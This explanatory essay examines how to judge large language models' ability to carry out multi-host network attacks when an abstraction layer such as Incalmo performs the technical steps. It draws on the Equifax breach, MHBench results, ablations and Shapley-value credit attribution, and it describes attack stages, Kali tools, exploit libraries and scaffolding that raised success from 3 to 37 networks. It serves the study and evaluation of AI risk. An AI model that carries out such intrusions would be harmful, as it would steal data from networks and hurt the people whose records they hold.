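# Judging AI cyber capability when added software carries out the technical steps

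## What does it mean to call a model capable of a network attack?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. When a program passes the model's output to a computer's command line, the model can operate the computer, for example by listing files, installing software or contacting other machines. A security team can use this ability to find weak points in its own network, but a thief can also use it to break in. AI developers and government institutes therefore test new models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attack and defence, and publish conclusions about how dangerous the models are.

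Whether a model is judged capable of a network attack can depend on the software that testers place between the model and the network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two runs of Claude Sonnet 3.5 against the same simulated network. In one run, the model had a shell (a program that carries out typed commands) on a machine stocked with security tools. It searched its own machine for files and passwords but never scanned the network it was meant to attack. It described its surroundings as a "highly restricted environment" and ended the run. In the other run, the model sent requests such as "scan this network" to a toolkit named Incalmo, which turned them into working commands, and the model took data from 48 databases.

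A later model, Sonnet 4, showed the same kind of gap. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) found that it reached at least one valuable target in 3 of 40 simulated networks with a shell and in 37 of 40 with the toolkit. The results fit two descriptions equally well: the model had an ability that was hidden when it used a shell, or the toolkit is capable and the model operates it. "Capable" therefore needs a clearer definition before anyone can apply it to these models.

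### The stages of an attack

Many earlier hacking tests for models were puzzles that took place on a single computer or didn't involve breaking into one at all. A multi-host attack is harder because the valuable data usually sits on a machine that outsiders cannot reach directly. The intruder has to take over one computer, use it to reach the next, and keep control of each along the way.

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour that lists 15 tactics. Five of them form the basic structure of most multi-host attacks: reconnaissance (gathering information for planning), initial access (getting into the network), lateral movement (moving between machines inside it), privilege escalation (gaining higher-level permissions) and exfiltration (stealing the data). In real intrusions, attackers repeat and reorder these tactics.

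The usual example is the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau, which Anthropic's simulated network imitates. The fullest public account is *Data Protection* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. For reconnaissance, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems on 10 March 2017 for a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used package for building web applications. A US government team had publicised the flaw two days earlier. The scan found a vulnerable server behind the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. For initial access, the intruders used software from an unidentified source to exploit the flaw. They confirmed that they could run commands but took nothing at that point.

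On 13 May, in what Equifax officials described as a separate incident, attackers entered the portal again. Their queries to other databases led them to a store of personal data that also held unencrypted usernames and passwords. With these they went beyond the three databases that served the portal and into 48 unrelated ones, because Equifax had not isolated its databases from each other. GAO describes no separate step of privilege escalation; the passwords gave the attackers the extra access. (In 30 of the 40 networks that Singer and colleagues built, by contrast, the attacker's goal is to escalate to full administrative control of particular machines.) The attackers then ran about 9,000 queries, some of which returned personal data, and sent the data out in small pieces through ordinary encrypted web traffic. A device that should have inspected this traffic did not, because its digital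 certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. The attack went on for about 76 days before staff noticed, and it exposed the data of at least 145.5 million people in the United States.

Two details of the Equifax breach matter for judging models. First, the people who initially got in did not, as far as anyone knows, write their own exploit. GAO considers this typical, saying that "off-the-shelf tools are usually enough" for a successful attack. Few would call the intruders incapable for that reason. Second, the attackers put a lot of effort into hiding. MITRE lists stealth as a separate tactic, yet the simulated networks in the Incalmo research had no active defences, as Anthropic acknowledged in its summary of the work. A model that "completes the Equifax attack" on such a network has found the path to the data without having to stay hidden for 76 days, as the real attackers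 did.

Criminals already use AI in every part of this sequence. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found AI use in all 14 tactics that ATT&CK then listed. But that finding combines hundreds of accounts, so it doesn't show that any one model carried an attack from the first scan to the stolen file. A multi-host test measures whether a model can complete that whole chain.

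### Model, scaffold and abstraction layer

The model is only one part of the system that attacks a range. The rest, in the broad sense of the term, is the scaffold: the prompts that state the task, the tools the model may use, any memory that outlasts a single exchange, and a control loop. In each turn of the loop, the model proposes an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call the software that runs the loop the "harness" and keep "scaffold" for additions such as tools and memory, but many other writers treat the two words as synonyms.

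Without a scaffold, a model cannot attack a network, because it only produces text. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that an agent cannot operate at all below some minimum of scaffolding, that its completion rate rises steeply as it acquires a few basics such as a shell, and that further scaffolding improves safety and convenience but hardly changes the completion rate. The study expects the necessary minimum to vary with the setting, and it seems to differ for network attacks. Sonnet 4 already had a shell when it succeeded in 3 of 40 networks, and more software raised that to 37.

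The extra software there, Incalmo, was an abstraction layer, a component of the scaffold that accepts high-level orders and carries out the low-level commands. When the model orders a move from one machine to another, the layer looks up which known weaknesses the target has, picks a matching exploit from a library, runs it and reports whether it worked. The model doesn't need to know the exploit, or even the name of the flaw. Anthropic's summary of the research compares Incalmo to a translator. That comparison is fair for an order like "scan", but it slightly understates the layer's role in an order like "move to that machine", where the layer also supplies the expertise.

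### How much help is "unassisted"?

Here, a result is unassisted if a model obtains it with a command shell and standard public tools but no abstraction layer. It is assisted if the model has such a layer or comparable help from experts. There is no sharp line between the two, despite the names.

The shell in these experiments runs on Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testing that comes with "several hundred tools, configurations, and scripts". According to Kali Linux's *Kali Press Release*, these include Nmap, which scans for open ports and vulnerabilities, and Metasploit, a framework for breaking into systems that includes a library of exploits. Packt's *Searching the local exploit database* describes another standard item, a database of exploits that users can search offline. So a model with "only a shell" can use ready-made attacks, but it has to know that they exist, choose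 the right one, and set it up correctly.

Incalmo uses the same publicly available tools. Its scanning component runs Nmap, and its components for moving between machines can use exploits from Metasploit's library. Much of the difference between the two conditions is therefore whether the model or Incalmo operates the tools.

Some test setups give the model an intermediate level of help. The shell system behind the 3-in-40 result used a prompt that Singer and colleagues wrote with a security expert at a leading AI company, so even the weak baseline included some expert help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that testers gave the model Kali's tools and further cyber-specific tools in The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network where the attack takes 32 steps. That is more help than a plain Kali machine provides and, as far as the description goes, less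 than an abstraction layer provides.

The *mcp-kali-server* package in Kali Linux lets an AI model run the system's tools directly. Kali Linux's *Kali & LLM* (2026) shows a user asking for a port scan in ordinary English and getting one. In this setup, the person gives the high-level order and the model works out the command. With an abstraction layer such as Incalmo, the roles are nearly reversed, since the model gives the high-level order and other software works out the command. A model that does well in Kali's setup has therefore shown some of the knowledge that it would not need with an abstraction layer.

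If a line is needed, the most useful place to draw it is probably where software starts choosing the exploit and making it work. Until then, the model must supply technical knowledge, however good its tools are, but beyond that point it may need only a sensible plan. Even so, readers learn little from a report that a model succeeded "unassisted" unless the report lists what was on the machine.

### Other conditions inside the word "capable"

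The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, defines capabilities as the tasks a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Help is only one of those conditions. Testers also have to decide what counts as performing the task. Singer and colleagues record a success when the attacker gets any one critical asset, so one of Equifax's 48 databases is enough, and they separately count how many assets the attacker took.

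They also have to decide how often a model must succeed to count as capable. Using only a shell, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a successor of the model in the opening example, took data from the simulated Equifax network in two of five trials. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is repeated success. Two in five is a poor record for a company that wants to deploy an AI agent, but it may be enough for an attacker who can try again, at least where nobody is watching the network.

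### From test result to verdict

A model may fail a run because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing out a model's abilities is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes techniques ranging from better prompts to command-line access, agent scaffolds and teams of models that criticise each other's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. It warns that a tester who stops at the first failure may miss what a skilled attacker would later get out of the same model, and that attackers differ widely in how well they can use these techniques.

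Abstraction layers don't fit easily into this practice. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, distinguishes "spurious" bottlenecks, which testers could easily fix, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. Sonnet 3.5 spent its shell run searching the wrong machine, which looks like a failure that one more line of instructions might fix. An abstraction layer that chooses and runs exploits for the model is a much larger intervention, and people disagree about whether it removes an obstacle or replaces an ability the model lacks.

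What counts as "capable" affects an evaluator's verdict, the published conclusion about whether a model has a dangerous capability. Verdicts matter because developers have tied decisions to them. Several have adopted frontier AI safety frameworks, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as sets of protocols, typically in if-then form, for what a developer will do when its systems reach predefined thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists tests with Incalmo among the risk evaluations for the company's own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

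Developers can use a verdict on a model's capability to decide which requests it refuses, who may use it, and whether to release it. Errors in either direction cause problems. Safeguards in OpenAI's public service stopped Singer and colleagues from testing some of its models, although they aimed to help defenders. Underestimating capability is hardest to correct with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. If a developer publishes such a model because it failed with a shell, someone else can add an abstraction layer a year later, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies already downloaded.

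For a model that fails with a shell and succeeds with an abstraction layer, three verdicts are available.

One answer is "not capable". This answer judges the model by its unassisted result and credits anything further to the software. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, have used similar reasoning. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a cyber inability argument. But a model may fail before it reaches the step that would test the ability in question. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not finish a cyber range that simulates industrial equipment, the AI Security Institute warned that this "does not necessarily show" that the model is bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. Similarly, Anthropic concluded from Sonnet 3.5's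 shell run that the model "lacked this capability entirely", referring to building a working exploit, but the run ended during reconnaissance, before the model could try to build one.

On one view, a model is capable of a network attack if it succeeds with any scaffold, because attackers will use whatever software works. This standard guards against underestimating the model, but it sets no limit on how much the software can help. The software could in principle do nearly everything and leave the model one trivial step, and the model would still count as capable.

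The remaining verdict is "capable on condition that specified help is available". It matches what the experiments found, and an evaluator who gives it must specify the help, including who chose the exploits, which flaws the layer could handle, and whether anyone defended the network. It is also the hardest verdict to act on, because a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard has to estimate whether real attackers have that help or could soon get it. The answer is not obvious for Incalmo. Its code is public, but Anthropic cautioned that Incalmo's builders made some of its tools with the test scenarios in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new tools.

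## What did models achieve with and without the Incalmo attack software?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built Incalmo and published two rather different accounts of it. Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, tested six models on ten simulated networks. The November 2025 version, titled *Incalmo*, covers 40 networks and newer models, and reports the result of 37 networks against 3. Anthropic's summary describes only the smaller study. The two versions agree on the main finding, but their figures measure somewhat different things and cannot be pooled.

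### How Incalmo works

Incalmo's design was based on the failures of models that had only a shell. These models kept giving commands that could not help them, and they often got the useful commands wrong.

With Incalmo, the model can order only five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges on a machine, search a machine for information, and extract data. The tasks are deliberately broad. In the Equifax breach, breaking into a web server through a software flaw and logging in to a database with a stolen password were technically very different, but in Incalmo both count as moving to another machine. Finding passwords and finding customer records both count as searching a machine for information.

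For each order, Incalmo runs a "task agent", which is ordinary code that people wrote in advance. Despite the name, it contains no language model.

Three services support the task agents. The environment state service is a database of what the attacker has learned, including machines, open services, weaknesses and stolen passwords. It starts almost empty, and every completed task adds to it. The attack graph service uses that database to list ways to get from a machine the attacker controls to a chosen target. The early version did this by brute-force search, which Singer and colleagues consider good enough for networks of hundreds of machines. The third service keeps control of infected machines and passes commands to them. For this, the early version used Caldera, an open-source program from MITRE that security teams use to imitate attackers.

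Suppose the model has taken over a database on the Equifax-style network and orders Incalmo to extract the data. The model names only the machine, without choosing a route or writing any commands. Because the database sits on an inner network, the task agent queries the attack graph service, which uses the known machines and the services they run to find a route out. One possible route goes through a web server. The task agent copies the file there over an encrypted login connection, then downloads it as ordinary web traffic. Another piece of code reads the output of these commands and updates Incalmo's own database. The model gets back one line with the name of the stolen file.

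Singer and colleagues describe a whole attack of this kind, by Sonnet 3.5 on the Equifax-style network. The model first queried which machines it controlled, and the answer was one, outside the target network. It then ordered a scan of the address range in its instructions, which revealed two web servers. Anthropic notes that this single order, which took seconds, found the machines and identified their services. Next the model ordered a move to one of the servers without first using the attack graph service to check that it was vulnerable, and the task agent found and used a flaw. A search of the server turned up passwords for 48 databases. The model moved to one of them, searched it, extracted its data, and repeated this until it had the data from all 48.

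The model still had to recognize that the passwords were worth using, decide where to go next, and carry on after the first theft. It also had to learn an unfamiliar interface from 147 lines of documentation. In the early version, it wrote its instructions as short Python functions, which could combine several tasks. When a function contained an error, Incalmo returned the error message so that the model could try again.

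The prompts were otherwise similar. The researchers began both the Incalmo prompt and one of the shell prompts by telling the model that it is a "world-class white hat hacker" in a security exercise, and they set the same goal in each. The difference in results is therefore unlikely to come from how they described the job.

### The test networks

The 40 networks in the November version form a benchmark called MHBench, and each has between 22 and 50 computers. Singer and colleagues designed ten of them by hand, drawing on real breaches, common office layouts and earlier research. These ten give a good idea of what the attacker faces.

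The Equifax-style network has two web servers with the same Apache Struts flaw as Equifax's real servers, and one of them holds a plain-text file of database passwords. Another network imitates the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The attacker starts on an office computer, as if a password had already leaked, and has to reach the machines that control physical equipment. The rest are more schematic. In the "chain" networks, each of 25 machines holds the password to one other machine. In the "star" networks, 25 machines share one network, and each has a weakness. The "dumbbell" networks pair 15 web servers with 15 databases. Harder variants of these three designs also require the attacker to gain administrator privileges before reading the data.

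The November version gives the number of databases in the Equifax-style network as 25 in one passage and 48 elsewhere. The correct number is almost certainly 48, because the network has 50 machines, two of which are web servers, and there are 48 passwords and 48 goals. Several of the other networks have 25 machines, which may explain the error.

In both versions, each model had five trials on a network, with a limit of 75 minutes per trial. The headline measure in the November version is generous because obtaining one critical asset (a key machine or an important file) in any of the five trials counts as success. A system with a 20% chance in each trial would still succeed on about 67% of networks by this measure, since the chance of failing five independent trials is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Singer and colleagues argue that the best trial should count because a real attacker can run the model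 again. That is reasonable for a network without defenders, but less so where a failed attempt would alert someone.

The early version used a finer scale. It separated full success, in which the attacker achieves every goal, from partial success, which requires only one. It also measured a model's progress with an attack graph, a map in which each point is a state the attacker can reach, such as controlling a particular server, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. Some states are starting points and some are goals. The graph for the Equifax-style network has 246 states, 48 of which are goals. A model's coverage is the share of all states that it reached.

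### Results with a shell and with Incalmo

In the early version, Singer and colleagues gave three models a shell and ran each model five times on each of the ten networks. Only one of these 150 trials produced anything of value, when Sonnet 3.5 took one of 25 files from the easier chain network. The researchers also tried PentestGPT, a research tool that uses a language model to advise a human security tester. A person typed the commands it suggested without adding any ideas, and this failed on every network.

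With Incalmo, at least one of six models took something from nine of the ten networks, and on five networks at least one model achieved every goal. All six models took some of the data on the Equifax-style network, and four took all of it. Those four models reached more than 99% of the states in the Equifax graph with Incalmo, but only 0.8% with a shell instead. The 0.8% is about two of the graph's 246 states, perhaps just the discovery of the two web servers.

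The November version repeated the comparison with Sonnet 4 on the larger set. Without Incalmo, the best shell system succeeded on 3 networks. The same generous measure applied to both conditions and required only one asset in one of five attempts, but the shell systems still failed on 37 networks.

| | Early version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 10, with 25 to 50 computers | 40, with 22 to 50 computers |
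| Models in the main comparison | Six with Incalmo, three with a shell | Sonnet 4 |
| Networks with any success, shell | 1 | 3 |
| Networks with any success, Incalmo | 9 | 37 |

The assisted results were also fairly reliable. In 28 of the 40 networks, Incalmo with Sonnet 4 acquired at least one asset in all five trials. In nine others it succeeded in only some trials, so less than a quarter of the 37 successes depended on counting each network's best trial.

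Acquiring all of a network's assets was much harder than acquiring some of them. In the early version, only Haiku 3.5, Anthropic's smaller model, achieved every goal in all five trials on any network, and it did so on the Colonial Pipeline-style network. The next best result was from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took all the Equifax data in four of five trials. Models often acquired one asset and then stopped, although querying the attack graph service would have shown them other open paths. Singer and colleagues suspect that models don't make full use of the service because they have seen few examples of such attacks in training.

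The one network on which every model failed in the early version was an office-style layout of 40 machines. It was also the only one where the attacker had to scan twice, first from outside and then from a machine within. The best models never ordered the second scan because other possible targets distracted them, though Incalmo could have carried it out. This looks like a failure of planning, and it is some further evidence that the software does not do the whole job by itself. The researchers partly blame Incalmo, since its attack graph service could not represent a firewall that lets some machines through and blocks others.

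### Why models failed with a shell

To find out what went wrong, Singer and colleagues compared the models' commands with a correct solution. They did this for only two networks, because someone had to write each solution by hand. In the early version, these were the Equifax-style network, where the models had done worst, and the easier chain network, where they had done best.

They sorted the commands into three groups. A command was irrelevant if the correct solution never used that tool on that machine. Password guessing was irrelevant, for example, because no password on these two networks could be guessed. A command was relevant but wrongly executed if it used the right tool on the right machine with the wrong settings, or if it returned an error. All other commands were counted as correct.

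Between 28% and 81% of commands were irrelevant, depending on the model and the network, and another 9% to 32% were relevant but wrongly executed. Of the 235 correct commands, 229 only located machines on the network and found no weaknesses in them. In a similar analysis of tasks in the November version, 47% to 90% were irrelevant and 6% to 41% were wrongly executed.

The two figures do not reliably separate poor judgement (the larger figure) from poor technical skill (the smaller one).

 

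The two kinds of error are connected. Models often ran a vulnerability scan with the wrong settings, and the scan reported no vulnerabilities. A model that believes this result will try something else, which will probably count as irrelevant. The "irrelevant" label also depends on hindsight. A human tester on an unfamiliar network can't tell that guessing passwords is hopeless, and might well spend some time on it. Singer and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for skilled people, so it is unknown how much of the irrelevant share is ordinary exploration.

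The failure of one shell system in the November version is weak evidence about what a model can do with a shell, because its prompt directed the model to the wrong operating system. The prompt came from CyberSecEval 3, a set of security tests by Meta, and instructed the model to look for weaknesses in Windows and evade Windows security tools. But the privilege-escalation flaws in the hand-built networks are in components of Linux and similar systems. The researchers' own prompt doesn't have this problem, so it is a fairer baseline.

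### Removing parts of Incalmo

Singer and colleagues investigated which of the system's many parts produce the improvement. They used ablations, which are experiments that remove one component and measure what the rest can do.

The most drastic ablation removed the five high-level tasks. In the early version, the models instead received 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or running the exploit for Apache Struts, and could still query the environment state and attack graph services. None of the six models achieved any goal on any of the ten networks. The November version tested ten models, also on ten networks, with the same result.

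This result is surprising because the 19 actions included working exploits. The models only had to run the right actions in the right order with the right details, and they could not. Incalmo must therefore supply more than knowledge of exploits. Combining many small steps into one dependable order seems to matter at least as much.

However, some of the failure may come from an awkward set of actions. The 19 actions were an interface new to every model, whereas models have been trained on many shell commands. Sonnet 3.5 did worse with the 19 actions than with a plain shell, which it had at least used to steal one file. Models might have done better with a better-designed set at the same low level.

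Another ablation kept the high-level tasks but stopped the models from querying the two services. The task agents could still use the services, so this tested only whether the planning model benefits from seeing the information. The benefit was moderate. In the early version, each model achieved some or all of the goals on one to five more networks with access than without it. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini achieved partial success on only two networks without access.

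A model's size mattered less than whether it had Incalmo. Singer and colleagues tested a large and a small model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On five of the ten networks, at least one small model with Incalmo achieved every goal. No large model with a shell achieved every goal on any network. On the easier chain network, Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo took all 25 files, while the larger Sonnet 3.5 with a shell took one. Anthropic points out that Sonnet 3.5 did better than Haiku 3.5 when both used a shell. Incalmo seems to remove much of the work for which a larger model is useful.

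Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's small model, was the exception to the general rise in coverage, so an abstraction layer does not make every model a competent attacker. It is harder to divide the credit between the model and the software. These ablations provide some evidence on this but don't settle it.

In the November version, the researchers also ran MITRE's Caldera program, which uses no language model, as a baseline, and it failed. Its failure shows that not every automated attack program would have done as well on these networks. It is weaker evidence about whether Incalmo needs a model, because Caldera's built-in library supported none of Incalmo's five tasks, so the researchers had to write the code for all of them. A closer comparison would keep Incalmo's task agents and replace the model with a simple script that tries every path the attack graph service lists. If the script did nearly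 as well as Sonnet 4, that would suggest the model contributed little to the 37 successes.

### How far the results reach

All the weaknesses in the test networks were publicly known, and Incalmo had the means to exploit them. The early version contained five exploits, which appear to match the flaws in the ten hand-built networks exactly. Apart from exposed passwords, the descriptions of those networks list five flaws: the one in Apache Struts, two in a standard Linux program for granting administrator rights, a badly configured password file and a badly configured network utility. If a model on a real network ordered a move to a machine with a different flaw, Incalmo could not carry it out. The success rates therefore measure how well models plan when the software can handle every technical obstacle.

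The networks also had no defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. The researchers, mainly from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on eight MHBench networks without Incalmo, using standard attack tools and a different scaffold. The model captured 67 of 164 flags, which are files that prove an attacker got in. The researchers then added AI agents to defend two of the networks, a six-machine version of the Equifax design and a 30-machine office network.

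The defenders' effect depended on where they were. When one defender was on one of the small network's two web servers, the attacker got in through the other, which had the same flaw, and still took four of the six flags. With a defender on every machine, or a single defender with administrator rights over the whole network, the attacker took none. The same two arrangements cut its total on the larger network from 20 flags to zero.

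Those zeros overstate the protection a company could expect. On the larger network, the defenders set every machine to refuse connections by default, which made the servers unreachable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues scored the defence by the flags it protected and deducted nothing for services that stopped working, although a business would have a serious problem if its website went offline. The defenders also had administrator passwords and full knowledge of the network. Even so, on the small network with its single defender, a partial defence slowed the attacker by more than 20 minutes in one run without stopping it.

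Some of Incalmo's researchers have since proposed leaderboards on which automated attackers and defenders compete, in *The Cyber Autonomy Arena* (Singer, Adiga and colleagues, 2026). Adiga's *Establishing Systems Level Competitive Leaderboards for Network Security* mentions early findings that AI defenders can thwart AI attackers. Neither the 37 successes nor the 3 came from a contest between automated attackers and defenders.

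OpenAI's safeguards kept some models out of the early study, including o1, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such models might have coped better with a shell, so their absence could make the difference between the two conditions look larger than it was across the best models of the time. The comparison also soon became dated. Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of the networks without Incalmo, although it could make no progress on five of the nine.

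## Does the success belong to the model, the software or the pair?

Sonnet 4 succeeded on 34 more networks with Incalmo than with a shell. An evaluator could credit the gain to the model, which planned the attacks, to the software, which carried them out, or to the pair. The choice matters in practice because a developer releases only the model, and other people decide whether to connect it to software like Incalmo.

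### Judging the model alone

With Incalmo, the model gives the order and the software breaks in. This is like a tenant calling a locksmith to open a door, which doesn't show that the tenant can pick locks. Counting the break-in as the model's ability would make the judgment of the model depend on a program that most of its users will never have.

In one experiment, Singer and colleagues replaced Incalmo's ordinary code with language-model agents. One copy of Sonnet 3.5 planned the attack and other copies carried out its orders, with up to ten interactions per order. On three networks, including the Equifax-style one, this all-model system acquired nothing. Sonnet 3.5 could plan an attack for Incalmo to execute, but it could not replace the code that carried out the steps.

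The researchers also replaced one agent at a time. When a Sonnet 3.5 agent handled the moves between machines and ordinary code did the rest, the system obtained critical assets on all three networks. This counts against the view that the layer mainly contributes skill with exploits, since much of Incalmo's exploit library is for moving between machines. The agent may have used ready-made exploits, and it still had Incalmo's service for controlling infected machines, so the result doesn't show that it could break in unaided. But in the earlier ablation, models had working exploits among their 19 small actions and achieved nothing. Together, the two experiments suggest that the models mainly lacked the ability to get every step right over a long attack. That is still a reason, though not the usual one, to call the model incapable on its own.

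A harder problem for this position is that nobody has tested the model alone. Even the 3 successes "without help" relied on ready-made attack tools and some expert prompting. Anyone who wants to judge only the model has to explain why those tools count as part of its normal setup and Incalmo does not.

### Judging the pair

Evaluators should test systems, because the system that carries out an attack does the harm. The Equifax breach, for example, harmed the people whose data was stolen regardless of whether the intruders had written their own exploit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, makes a related point about regulation, calling the model a "decidedly suboptimal regulatory target" because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware.

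*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) provides a vocabulary for this view. The paper comes from Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI models. Its framework centres on the AI system, meaning the model plus things such as its prompts and any databases it draws on. It also singles out affordances, the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world, such as internet access.

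A system's contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain for itself. For example, adding two six-digit numbers is a reachable capability for a model that can't do it unaided but can browse the web, where it could find a calculator. Absolute capabilities are what the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.

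In these terms, Sonnet 4 gained a contextual capability when the researchers connected it to Incalmo. It is less clear whether the capability was already reachable from the shell. Incalmo's code is public, so a model with internet access could in principle download it and read the documentation, much as the other model could find a calculator. The published experiments don't settle this, because the researchers set Incalmo up themselves.

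Sharkey and colleagues describe a case very close to Incalmo, in which a model may be unable to conduct cyberattacks but a system whose prompt includes documentation for attack software may be able to. They recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances, including its scaffolding. They also warn that behavioural tests can show that a system has a capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one. By that standard, 37 failures with a shell don't establish that Sonnet 4 was incapable.

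A developer can audit the pairs of model and software it deploys, but it can't audit every pair that strangers will assemble from a model they have downloaded. Judging the model by its absolute capability doesn't solve this, because the hypothetical affordances could include a program that performs the entire attack once the model starts it. Almost any model would then count as capable of the attack. Sharkey and colleagues avoid this result by treating absolute capabilities and affordances as separate reasons for closer auditing.

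### Stating the conditions

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a definition that at first seems to credit success to the model. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions in which, across a range of tests, the model succeeds at the task whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. "Trying" in this sense doesn't require the model to have intentions.

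Background conditions matter because poor ones can hide an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man named Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in a badly lit room, but he still has his expertise. For a language model, they count almost everything outside the core mathematical function as background, including the prompt and the scaffold. If Incalmo also counts as background, then Sonnet 4 can attack these networks, because it reliably does so under some conditions.

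Another passage in the same paper gives some support to crediting the pair. Harding and Sharadin write that when scaffolding becomes especially complex, it seems appropriate to treat it as a change to the model's architecture that creates a new model. Their example is software that chains many model calls together, and it isn't obvious whether Incalmo's ordinary code is complex in the relevant way. Their general rule is that a feature belongs to the model to the extent that it stays fixed in every evaluation. Under this rule, Incalmo would be background again, because it is present in some evaluations and absent in others. They regard the choice as largely a matter of convention, so we can't use their account to decide whether the model, Incalmo or the pair deserves credit for the 34 networks.

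Harding and Sharadin's distinction between general and deployment-specific abilities is useful for framing a conditional verdict. To judge a deployment-specific ability, the evaluator fixes the conditions that the model will meet in use. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the ability in that deployment. "Capable of attacking networks with known flaws when it has Incalmo" describes a deployment-specific ability, and the claim can be true whatever one thinks about the model's general ability.

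Harding and Sharadin also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. An inexperienced programmer might be able to create malware using a model that can't create malware itself. They leave what people can do with models to other work, but it is often what matters most in security.

A verdict that a model can complete a task given certain help shows little about the model if the help is extensive enough. Evaluators would therefore need some measure of how much help they gave. For further training, Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computing power needed to bring out an ability could indicate how hard it is to elicit. Evaluators could similarly report how much expert labour went into an abstraction layer.

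### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

An evaluator could try to divide credit for the successes between the model and the software. A standard method is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), a study of credit-loss forecasts, explains that this method gives each contributor the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the contributors could join. The shares always sum to the total.

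Take the 40 networks. The model with a shell succeeded on 3 and the model with Incalmo succeeded on 37. Assume for now that Incalmo without a model would succeed on none. With two contributors there are two orders:

- If the model joins first, it adds 3 networks, and the layer then adds 34.
- If the layer joins first, it adds 0 networks, and the model then adds 37.

The model's share is (3 + 37) / 2 = 20, and the layer's share is (34 + 0) / 2 = 17. These shares could be misread as a finding that the model contributed slightly more than half.

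That reading would be a mistake. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) supplements Shapley values with interaction terms, which isolate what parts achieve only in combination. Here the interaction is 37 − 3 − 0 = 34 networks. The Shapley formula gives each side half of it, so the model comes out ahead only because of the 3 networks it managed with a shell. No measurement supports the equal split, which follows from a rule that contributors with interchangeable roles in the arithmetic must receive equal credit.

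When both parts are needed, that rule can hide what a decision-maker wants to know. Suppose a safe opens only with two keys. The bank manager keeps one, and every hardware shop sells the other. The rule gives each key half the credit, but someone who wants to protect the money should worry about the manager's key.

The shares also depend on how many parts the analyst counts. If Incalmo's high-level tasks and information services counted as two contributors, and both were indispensable (the services aren't quite), the 34 joint successes would split three ways. The model's share would then fall from 20 to about 14 without any change in the experiment. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculated Shapley values for five components of a scaffold, using all 32 combinations, and found that components interfere with each other. The pattern reversed between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter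 one, so a component's share for one model may not hold for another.

The credit also depends on how success is defined. If a network counted only when the attacker obtained an asset in all five trials, the shell would score 0 and Incalmo 28, so each side would get 14. Chandradevan and colleagues found a larger change when they divided the gains from training a search agent among four of its functions. For one model, producing the final answer received 38% of the credit under strict scoring and −5% under lenient scoring. Much of the apparent gain came from putting answers in the required format.

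### Could the layer succeed without a model?

The assumed zero is the least well-supported number in the calculation. It is trivially correct because Incalmo does nothing until it receives an order, but a short script could also give orders. MITRE's Caldera program failed as an automated baseline, but it chose from its own library of actions and often attacked the attacker's own machine. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that a script giving orders to Incalmo's task agents would fail too, and it doesn't justify the zero.

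*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025), from the same Carnegie Mellon group, reports experiments closer to the missing comparison, though they were run for a different purpose. It describes a system for testing cyber deception, which uses things like fake machines and passwords to waste an attacker's time. Perry's scripted attackers use the same five kinds of high-level action as Incalmo but contain no language model. One script follows a route through the network as far as it goes, then backs up and tries another.

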